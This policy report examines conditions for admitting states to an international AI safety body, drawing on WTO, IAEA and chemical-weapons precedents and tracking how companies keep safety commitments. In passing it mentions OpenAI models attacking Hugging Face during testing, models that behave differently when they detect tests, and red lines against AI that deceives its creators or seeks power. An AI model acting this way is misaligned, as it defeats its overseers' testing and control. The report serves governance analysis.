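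Qin identified seven areas, including judicial review and foreign investment, in which China accepted "WTO-plus" obligations, meaning duties beyond the ordinary WTO rules. China had to translate all its trade laws and regulations into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of their taking effect. It had to answer questions about its trade measures from any person, company or member, normally within 30 days. It also promised to let markets set most prices and not to influence the commercial decisions of state-owned companies.

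China also accepted "WTO-minus" terms, which gave it less protection than other members had. Its trading partners could apply special anti-dumping rules to its exports for 15 years and special restrictions on surges in particular exports for 12 years.

WTO members also required China to undergo nine special compliance reviews in its first ten years, each involving 16 WTO bodies and then the General Council. The ordinary schedule would have meant a general policy review every four years. The first special review ended in December 2002 with no conclusion on China's compliance and no recommendations. Qin cites press reports that China had refused to give written answers to written questions from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada. China had negotiated for 15 years to join, but once it was a member it had much less reason to cooperate with the reviews. Other members could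 still enforce its commitments through the WTO's dispute procedure.

Qin objected that rules written for one member undermine a system meant to apply the same rules to all. Qin also thought China almost certain to breach some of the transparency terms, and by the end of 2002 American officials were already reporting delays in translation. When a state cannot meet an entry condition, both sides learn to tolerate violations. But terms that are unequal on paper can sometimes make conduct more equal. Qin accepted that the market-economy commitments did not necessarily require China to do more than established market economies already did.

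According to *The Conundrum of WTO Accession Protocols* (Qin, 2014), the WTO, unlike other international organisations, can hold new members to stricter rules than its original members. Negotiated entry also allows disputes unrelated to trade policy to affect admission. When the WTO's predecessor set up a working party for Chinese Taipei, the name under which Taiwan later joined, the chairman stated that members should adopt China's accession agreement first, as the WTO's record of the decision shows. Chinese Taipei's admission therefore depended partly on how quickly China finished its negotiations.

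### Strict entry or strict duties

| Body | Condition before entry | Duty after entry | Decision rule | Room for political refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Able and willing to meet obligations, with regard to the UN Charter | General duties of membership; inspections mainly under separate agreements | Simple majority of Board, then of General Conference | Some: the test is vague, but one state cannot block |
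| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Five factors, including export controls and the NPT or an equivalent | Apply non-binding guidelines through national law | Consensus | Very large: any participant can block |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Being a state | Declare within 30 days, destroy any weapons, accept inspections | No vote | Almost none |
| WTO | Reforms and market access agreed in negotiation | Common rules plus individual commitments, enforceable in disputes | Two-thirds on paper, consensus in practice | Large: members can delay or add terms |

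Strict entry rules give members leverage while a candidate wants something from them and they can still refuse it. The rules can lead the state to pass new laws before it gains any benefit. But they only check whether the state qualifies on one date, and a later government may repeal the laws or underfund the regulator. They also don't address founding members, who usually join without being examined.

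Strict duties continue for as long as a state is a member, and they can bind founders and newcomers alike. They cost more to enforce, because somebody has to inspect members and respond to violations. A state that breaks the rules may also have a vote on the response. Repeated audits, as in aviation and anti-money-laundering work, can help keep standards from slipping after a state joins.

The chemical convention is the better starting point for an AI body that needs rivals as members. The body could require a few things that anyone can confirm, such as a regulator with legal authority over developers and written consent to inspection. It should then automatically admit any state that meets these conditions, and could impose heavier duties soon after entry. Most of the factors the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers are technical too, but that did not help India, because any participant could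 block its admission for any reason. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over something. A veto over sharing sensitive technology would do less harm than a veto over membership, since a state could still accept inspections without receiving the technology.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

WTO members could set hard terms for China because it was a latecomer that wanted secure access to their markets. The most important states in frontier AI, however, would probably be founders of any serious AI body. The United States and China would then write the entry terms, and harsh ones would fall mainly on host states and smaller countries. To cover most of the world's frontier developers, duties would have to apply to founders as well.

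The chemical convention has a simpler task, because every party accepts the same prohibition. Members of an AI body would mostly want to keep building the technology it supervises. They would have to agree on which models or training runs are dangerous, and revise that answer as the technology changed. The NPT avoids a similar problem by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967. Even so, Kimball reported that one government worried that admitting India to the suppliers' group would reopen that definition. No comparable date separates frontier states from the rest, and a country could move from one group to the other with a single successful model.

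AI also changes too quickly for accession negotiations as long as China's, which took 15 years. A compute threshold written at the start would be useless by the end, and even the IAEA's annual vote could come after a new generation of models. Entry conditions would have to refer to a standard that a technical body can update, and members would have to agree in advance to accept the updates.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If a state misuses an IAEA project and does not correct the misuse, the agency can suspend its help and withdraw the material and equipment it supplied. Nobody can reliably take back model weights once a government has copied them, which strengthens the case for strict entry rules in a joint development project.

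The chemical industry is the nearest parallel to private AI developers, since governments are responsible for what companies do in their plants. But a chemical plant stays in one country, while an AI company can have its headquarters in one state, train a model on rented machines in another and serve customers from a third. The terms of a state's admission would therefore have to specify which government is responsible for each part of that work. Otherwise, a developer could operate in three member states without any of them supervising the whole.

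## Which conditions a state would have to meet

An AI body that admits any state meeting a few confirmable conditions could draw them from existing proposals by researchers, companies and campaigners, though most were written as treaty rules or national laws, not as entry requirements. Nine conditions come up repeatedly: legal authority over developers, a threshold that triggers oversight, safety assessment before training or release, power to halt a system, security for model weights, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside evaluators, and a ban on transferring restricted technology to states outside the body. Two documents, a proposed treaty and a statement by scientists, contain most of them.

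### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and draws on them to recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty". Under this treaty, developers could keep building large models, but if assessors found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to ensure that work on it paused.

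The treaty would regulate development above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would also revise the threshold and could add other measures of risk. The proposals the paper reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A low threshold would cover much of the AI development companies already do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

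Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- **Model audits.** Safety institutes or other public bodies test the model for dangerous capabilities and try to make it misbehave. They do so at intervals during development, and can examine some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers.
- **Security audits.** Auditors check how well the company protects its weights, source code and training data from theft.
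- **Governance audits.** Auditors review the company's procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear sites, where its teams read documents and interview employees.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, which are routine in other dangerous industries. Model audits are much less mature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make one. A government required to pause its leading company on such evidence would have an easy excuse to refuse.

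One response is to put the burden of proof on the developer. The treaty lets institutes demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set limit. It can draw on many kinds of evidence, but for now it would still rest partly on the same tests, because nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model produces its outputs.

The treaty would also require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. Ideally it would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China were both parties. China had no official safety institute when they wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. An entry rule should therefore require competent testing, whether or not an official safety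 institute does it.

### The Venice statement

Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a similar approach. They met in Venice in September 2024 for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins.

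IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each state to develop authorities that can detect and respond to domestic AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures". These measures would include model registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. The authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

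Developers would have to show their own authorities that their systems will not cross certain red lines. These come from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which the scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises them as ruling out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. A model well short of these capabilities would need only limited testing. Once a model passed an early-warning threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, and the state could require independent experts to approve the case before training or deployment continued.

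Two versions of the Venice statement are in circulation, and they define the safety case differently. One defines it as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The other, which Gardels published, requires the developer to demonstrate a low probability of harm in a "transparent, explainable manner". A developer would find the first much harder to satisfy today, so an admission rule that cited the statement would need to specify which version.

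The statement doesn't include democracy among its conditions, and it calls for states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The statement is good evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on a demanding list of conditions, but the scientists could not commit their governments to it.

### Other proposals and a test for companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes four duties for developers: notifying the government before a frontier training run, explaining how they protect their systems, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Each duty could become stricter over time. Notification, for example, might become a requirement for prior approval. States would have a strong reason to impose these duties, because states without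 a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips.

Others want to give regulators more power. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning safety institutes into independent national regulators that can enforce safety standards. Quartz (2026) reported that the developer Anthropic asked the US Congress to require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. An international body should be wary of copying the financial condition, since a small state laboratory or military project might fall below both figures.

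The superintelligence draft goes furthest on whistleblowers and trade. It would void any contract terms, such as non-disclosure clauses, that barred people from reporting violations, and parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would also block sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement.

Companies already set safety conditions for one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. According to its *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that it can develop such models or deploy them at scale. It must also support outside evaluations and research, commit to funding the forum's safety work for at least three years, and provide evidence that its safety reviews can delay or suspend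 a deployment.

States could borrow the idea of asking for evidence of a working process that can stop a release, which is easier to supply than evidence that a model is safe. The capability requirement makes sense for an association of developers, but it would keep host states out of an international body, and a developer might go to one of those states to avoid supervision.

### Three tests for each condition

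An entry condition is necessary if a state that met every other condition but not this one could still expose people abroad to serious harm. It is observable if an outsider can tell, from documents or agreed access, whether the state meets it. It is politically neutral if a democracy and a one-party state could both meet it without changing their system of government. These tests, the verdicts in the table and the minimal set that follows are original analysis and should not be attributed to the proposals above.

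| Condition | Necessary? | Observable? | Politically neutral? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority over developers | Yes | The law is; its use is partly | Yes, unless it requires an independent regulator | Keep |
| Threshold that triggers oversight | Yes | The rule is; secret training is not | Yes | Keep |
| Safety assessment | Yes | Partly | Yes, if limited to dangerous capabilities | Keep |
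| Power to halt a system | Yes | The law is | Yes | Keep |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Poorly | Yes, with domestic auditors | Keep as a legal duty |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Keep |
| Protected whistleblowers | Indirectly | Retaliation is hard to see | Doubtful | Add later |
| Access for outside evaluators | Yes, if "outside" means outside the company | Yes | Not if they must be foreign | Keep in part |
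| No transfers to non-members | Depends on the body's job | Partly | Doubtful | Add later |

Legal authority comes first because a government can't enforce the other rules without it. China and the United States would struggle to meet ControlAI's demand for an independent regulator. No Chinese agency is independent of the Communist Party, and a US president has considerable control over federal agencies. For safety, the regulator's separation from the companies it regulates matters more than its independence from political control, though this separation is harder to arrange where the state owns the developer.

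The compute threshold should be the same for everyone, and the body's technical staff would have to keep lowering it. The superintelligence draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP now would need about 4 × 10²² in five years (10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵), and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it.

A state has to assess powerful models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a check at release would have come too late. The assessment also has to cover dangerous capabilities, because testing only for forbidden political content doesn't show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

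Experts have supported independent assessment for some time. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that third-party audits before deployment would reduce it, and 70% to 91% agreed that sharing information about incidents and security threats would. Few other safety measures had as much support, though these figures are opinions and not measured effects.

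The power to halt a model's release has to be a separate condition from requiring safety assessments, because an assessment achieves little if nobody can act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework in which a federal body must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the evaluators miss their deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. A state could set up the same system and truthfully declare that it requires safety assessments.

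Security is the hardest of the retained conditions to check, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and the most likely thief may be another member. The condition still matters because weights stolen in one country can be used anywhere. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs. Requiring the fourth or fifth level would therefore have excluded every frontier state. A governance body could instead require a national law on security and regular audits by domestic firms, and accept that outsiders would see little more than the law and a certificate.

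Incident reporting needs an agreed definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later had not settled which incidents were "critical". States will also be reluctant to report anything that embarrasses them or involves their armed forces. But foreign victims often notice an incident themselves, so a member that never reports any will eventually look suspicious.

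Three conditions should be weakened or dropped. One is a promise of asylum for whistleblowers. They may be the best source of information about a secret project, so dropping this condition could make such projects harder to detect. But few governments would promise asylum to people who reveal each other's secrets, and many would treat such people as spies. Bahrain and Norway both accepted the weaker promise in the Paris Declaration, published by Government.nl, of confidential channels for reporting risks. Providing these channels could become a duty after a state is admitted.

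Evaluators must be independent of the developer, as the September call published by the President of the Republic of Finland also urged, but they should not have to be foreign. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, and would have to recognise one another's results. China is not going to give American officials access to its best model's weights in exchange for a seat, and the United States would refuse China the same access.

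A ban on transfers to non-members would be essential for a treaty that halts AI development, because a single buyer outside the treaty could continue development. It is less important for a body that only supervises safety, and it would force states to choose between membership and their trading partners. The superintelligence draft also permits chip sales between members, so if the United States and China both joined, the United States would come under pressure to allow sales to China that it has restricted. States could more easily accept a narrower rule that no member may host a training run that another member has halted.

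The minimum conditions are therefore legal authority, a common threshold, assessment independent of the developer, the power to halt, security for weights, incident reporting, and a ban on hosting halted runs. This list is longer than the Venice list, mainly because it makes the power to halt and security for weights explicit. Signing joint statements and hosting summits would not count towards admission, although they do count towards a country's rating in the 24-country assessment in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*.

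None of these conditions requires technical proof at entry, and none could require it yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools, such as computing meters built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance.

### Different duties for different states

A frontier state would have to meet all the conditions. A host state needs authority over data centres more than over developers. It should require cloud companies to know their customers and report very large training runs, and it needs the power to cut off a customer's compute. It must make operators protect any model weights stored in their data centres, and it must report incidents there. It doesn't need its own institute for testing models, since it could rely on assessments from the developer's home state or from the body itself. But if the developer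 comes from a country outside the body, someone other than its home state has to do the assessment before the training run starts, and the host must be willing to refuse the developer's business.

A state with neither developers nor large data centres could join by naming an office to send and receive incident warnings, and by agreeing to adopt the host-state rules before anyone opens a large data centre there. Further requirements would mostly test whether it can afford to regulate an industry it doesn't have.

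The body would need to define "large". The superintelligence draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a well-equipped university could make its country a host state. A safety body could set the limit far higher, at the point where a cluster could train a model above the common threshold in a reasonable time.

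### The EU, the United States, China and Norway

The European Union would come closest to meeting these conditions. Its AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice must keep a documented system for managing severe risks and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

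The Commission has also prepared detailed rules for using these powers. In its April comments on the rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed provisions that let the Commission order interim measures quickly and make providers switch off any logging that could track its tests. A provider that knew when the Commission was testing could change the model's behaviour during the tests.

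The AI Act's main gap is that it regulates a market. It exempts military AI. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so its rules are weaker for models that a company uses only internally. The EU would have to close that gap to meet the condition on assessment. It would probably also have to join in its own right, because the Commission holds powers that the member states do not.

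The United States has the most important developers and would have more trouble qualifying. Third Way, an American think tank, notes that vetting of frontier models is voluntary and that the responsible federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of only $15 million. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that an executive order in June 2026 sought voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, to test their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A bill introduced in the House the same month would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents within seven days. California has gone further than the federal government with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. However,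 this is a state law, and an international body would be admitting the country as a whole.

The US government can still stop a model. In 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models because it feared that users could bypass their safety controls, and Anthropic complied while disputing the decision. Third Way describes this as ad hoc governance, in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export-control directives. Such a power would count towards admission, but outsiders can't tell in advance when the government would use it. Export controls are also less suited to stopping a company from running a dangerous model in its own offices, because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners. The United States would need a law that makes assessment compulsory and gives a named agency the power to stop a model.

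China's position is almost the reverse. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Regulators can inspect providers, ask about their training data and order them to suspend a service. China therefore has both legal authority and a power to halt in published law. But the measures don't apply to models that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China, and information control is a large part of their purpose. To qualify, China would have to extend assessment to internal models and to capabilities such as cyberattack, which would not require changing its political system. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that ties extra scrutiny to compute, so thresholds are a familiar idea there too.

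Norway is a host state. Its Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, requires data centre operators to register with the national communications authority. That gives the government a list of operators, which many host states lack. But registration does not show what each customer is training, so Norway would also need rules on identifying customers and reporting large training runs, and the power to cut customers off. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that is building very large data centres, could adopt the same rules.

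None of the four would clearly pass today, and their gaps have little to do with how democratic they are. China's law is closer to the standard on compulsory assessment than US federal law, although many of the questions its assessments cover are the wrong ones.

### Would a minimal list be too weak?

A list of conditions that the United States and China can both accept may demand too little of either. Governments could pass the required laws, enforce them weakly and use their membership to deflect criticism. Companies could argue that any stricter national rule goes beyond what states have agreed internationally. Once many states have joined under weak conditions, they have a say in whether to strengthen those conditions.

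The usual reply is that the body can raise its standards later. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but are now extensive and intrusive. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests starting with a "level zero" agreement on preventing an AI catastrophe, which leaves out human rights and other values on which states disagree. Members could then add optional protocols. Bayer concedes that even level zero makes a value judgement by putting human survival ahead of corporate profit, but most governments would at least claim to share it.

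The nuclear example offers limited reassurance because the IAEA had decades to improve its safeguards, while an AI body may have only a few years before much more dangerous models arrive. Optional protocols also let the states that most need a stricter rule decline it. China's experience at the WTO suggests that a state cooperates less once it has what it joined for.

The founders would therefore do better to write the increases into the original agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas to list future protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. An AI body could go further and make some increases automatic unless a member won a vote to stop them. Letting foreign experts observe model audits would be a good first increase. It is too much to ask at entry, but until it happens the other members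 will rely on each government's own account of its companies.

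## What public records and self-declarations can show

A body that has adopted minimum conditions must check whether each candidate meets them. The cheapest method is desk screening of published documents, which may start from the candidate's self-declaration. Rival states can accept both methods fairly easily because neither gives foreigners access to a laboratory. But both depend on what governments and companies choose to publish, which usually shows what the rules are and seldom whether anyone follows them.

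### The assessment of 24 countries

The most detailed desk screening of national AI oversight so far is probably in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. They also led the programme's 2025 report (China Daily, 2025). Contributors came from organisations as different as Huawei and the British Standards Institution, but everyone in the writing group came from Chinese institutions or the Conference itself, which a sceptical government would notice.

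The assessors covered 13 high-income countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates; eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil; and Egypt, Ethiopia and India. They divided readiness for frontier AI risks into six dimensions: institutions, technical evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These contain 22 secondary indicators, such as incident reporting, and 130 tertiary indicators, each a yes-or-no question that an assessor can settle by finding a document.

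For every answer, assessors recorded the document's title, date and web address. They used news reports only to find primary sources. A general cybersecurity law did not count unless it mentioned AI, and passing a law did not count as evidence of applying it. Laws and institutions had to exist on 31 August 2026, while enforcement and other actions had to take place between January 2024 and that date. EU regulations counted for France, Germany and Italy. State and provincial laws could count if assessors noted their scope, so California's SB 53 could improve the answers for the United States.

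None of the 130 questions is about a country's form of government. The closest ones concern public consultation and complaint channels, which a one-party state can also provide. In this respect the questionnaire would suit a safety test. But an AI body would have to add questions on three of the seven minimum conditions: a compute threshold, the protection of model weights, and whether a country would host a training run that another country had halted.

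### How a country reaches a tier

For each secondary indicator, the assessors placed a country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They assigned tiers by checking conditions rather than adding up points, starting with S and stopping at the first tier whose conditions the country met.

Incident reporting shows how this works. It has six questions:

1. Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents?
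2. Does a law or formal rule require reporting?
3. Does reporting cover near misses?
4. Are there formal arrangements for sharing the information between institutions or with the public?
5. Since 2024, has the government published a record of receiving or handling a particular incident?
6. Has it responded officially to a domestic incident listed in a public database?

Tier A requires a yes to questions 1, 2 and 5. Tier S also requires a yes to question 4 and to either 3 or 6. A country reaches tier B with a yes to any one of questions 1, 2 and 4, or to both 5 and 6. A yes to only 5 or only 6 earns tier C. The results for six invented countries would be:

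| What assessors find | Questions answered yes | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, legal duty, near misses, sharing, one published case | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | S |
| Channel, legal duty, one published case | 1, 2, 5 | A |
| Channel, legal duty, near misses, sharing, no published case | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Channel only | 1 | B |
| One published case only | 5 | C |
| Nothing | None | D |

A country with a complete reporting law is in tier B, as is a country that has only set up a reporting channel. The first country is in tier B whether it has had no incidents, its regulator handles them in confidence, or everyone ignores the law. If its regulator publishes a single case, the country moves from B to S, even if it has ignored fifty others.

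Asking for evidence of action is a good idea because it stops a government from reaching the top tier with legislation alone. But an admission office should read the individual answers and ignore the tiers. It should also ask how many incident reports the regulator received and how it responded.

### What the assessors found

In the Conference's programme, tiers S and A count as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". By that measure, countries did much better at writing standards than at controlling the release of AI systems.

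| Secondary indicator | Share of countries in tier S or A | What tier A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | About two thirds | National AI standards, full participation in the international standards committee, and one supporting arrangement |
| Independent verification | Over 40% | An assessment or certification scheme, plus continuing supervision or a published finding |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | A channel, a legal duty and a published case |
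| Deployment controls | About a fifth | Powers to intervene, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024 |

Of the 24 countries, about two thirds had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents, and fewer than 30% had them for exchanging warnings and holding exercises with other countries.

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because tier A is easier to reach on some indicators than on others. A country can adopt an international standard word for word and count it as a national one. It can reach tier A for independent verification with a voluntary scheme and a rule on periodic reassessment, without publishing a finding about any AI system. But for deployment controls, a country whose regulator has ample powers and has never needed to use them can't rise above tier B. Some of the gap between standards and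 controls therefore comes from the scoring rules. The rest is probably real, since adopting a standard is much easier for a government than taking a product off the market.

The programme calculated no overall scores and warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking or as a judgement of any country's capacity. Even with better data, an admission office would need a separate pass mark for each condition rather than an overall score, because a country with excellent standards but no power to halt a model could earn a respectable average while failing a minimum condition.

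### What the documents leave out

Published law can make countries look more alike than they are. In an article that the World Internet Conference (2026) carried in April, Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative saw "a high degree of similarity" between EU, US and Chinese legislation on testing, deployment and monitoring. That is a fair description of the topics the laws cover, but an assessor who compared only topics would miss that US federal vetting is voluntary and that China's assessments serve largely to control information.

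Secret programmes are a more serious gap, because the assessment excludes military AI and a government is very unlikely to publish documents about a hidden training run. A state with an exemplary civilian regulator could be training a dangerous model in a defence laboratory without changing any of its answers. Desk screening therefore cannot rule out forbidden activity, even when it confirms that a law or an office exists.

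Relying on public records also favours states that publish more information. As the World Internet Conference acknowledged, a "no" only means that assessors found no evidence in the listed sources, and governments differ in how much they disclose and how accessible their websites are. This is likely to disadvantage poorer countries and governments that enforce rules without publicising it. The assessors chose their 24 countries partly because public information was available, so the problem would probably be worse among the more than 160 they left out.

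An admission system could reduce this bias by asking applicants to complete the questionnaire themselves and cite an article of law or a case file for every answer. Assessors would then check citations instead of searching for them, and regulators could submit confidential files that they would never put online. But applicants would choose what to show. If a seat depended on the answers, governments would also have reason to create whatever would improve their answers, such as a reporting channel, which a ministry can open in a week.

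The programme did not regard documents as sufficient either. It proposed three levels of verification:

- **Review of commitments.** Assessors compare what a developer promised with its compliance records.
- **Behavioural verification.** Testers examine how the model or the system built on it actually behaves.
- **Technical verification.** Tools provide evidence that does not rest on the developer's word, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a record of what it ran, and audits that protect private data.

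Desk screening belongs to the review of commitments. The evidence from AI companies gives some idea of how much such a review can reveal.

### Commitments to the White House and at Seoul

Outsiders have had more chance to check companies' declarations about AI safety than governments'. Leading developers made public promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes self-reporting without external verification as the only accountability mechanism for either set of promises. They therefore resemble what an international AI body would receive if it relied on declarations.

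Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including promises to test models and protect their weights, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

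The companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores listed there are consistent only with 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government.

A company could score low here without breaking its commitments, because only one of them required it to publish anything, and it may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate them and passed automatically. An admission screen needs a separate answer for conditions that do not apply, so that a country with no large data centres does not get full marks for supervising them.

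Wang and colleagues also had two people score every company independently, and they agreed on 76% of the answers. These scorers were on the same team and used a shared method. Assessors from rival governments would probably agree less often, and each disagreement could decide whether a state was admitted. A body would need to settle in advance what evidence is enough for a yes and who resolves disagreements between assessors.

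At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they would manage severe risks, before the next summit in France. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Four more companies signed later.

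Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so this was the easiest promise to monitor. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of their commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, listed twelve companies with published policies that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories without one. These were the three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, and five companies from other countries.

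Two fifths of the signatories had therefore failed to keep a promise that anyone could check. It is much harder to check whether a company would abandon a profitable model that crossed its threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance with the frameworks were still limited, partly because there were no standardised external audits.

### Vague promises and silent changes

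The twelve frameworks that companies did publish commit them to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

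This is a demanding benchmark for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The frameworks' wording is more useful to an AI body than the scores. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" where a company would have to do something costly, such as pausing development, which makes those promises hard to break. California fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but as Stelling and colleagues noted, it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law may even encourage companies to promise less.

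Companies also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. For eight of the revisions, the company published an account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to things like a commitment's scope, its strength or the point at which it applied. The companies' accounts failed to identify 64% of these changes, or 30% if any mention of the general type of commitment is accepted.

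Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially sped up research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an illustration. The new version referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

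The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did most of the initial coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and the 64% falls to 49% when the unit is a section of the document instead of a single commitment. The tendency towards weaker commitments is more certain, since it persisted when Zhu left out any one company and when other AI models coded a sample.

States can weaken their laws in the same way after joining. An AI body should keep a dated copy of every law and framework it relied on, and require members to submit every revision with all changes marked. Zhu tested this remedy on one revision for which Anthropic had published a marked-up copy. The copy showed all five material changes, but the company's two written summaries missed two of them. Neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice requires such a copy, although both require companies to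 explain their revisions.

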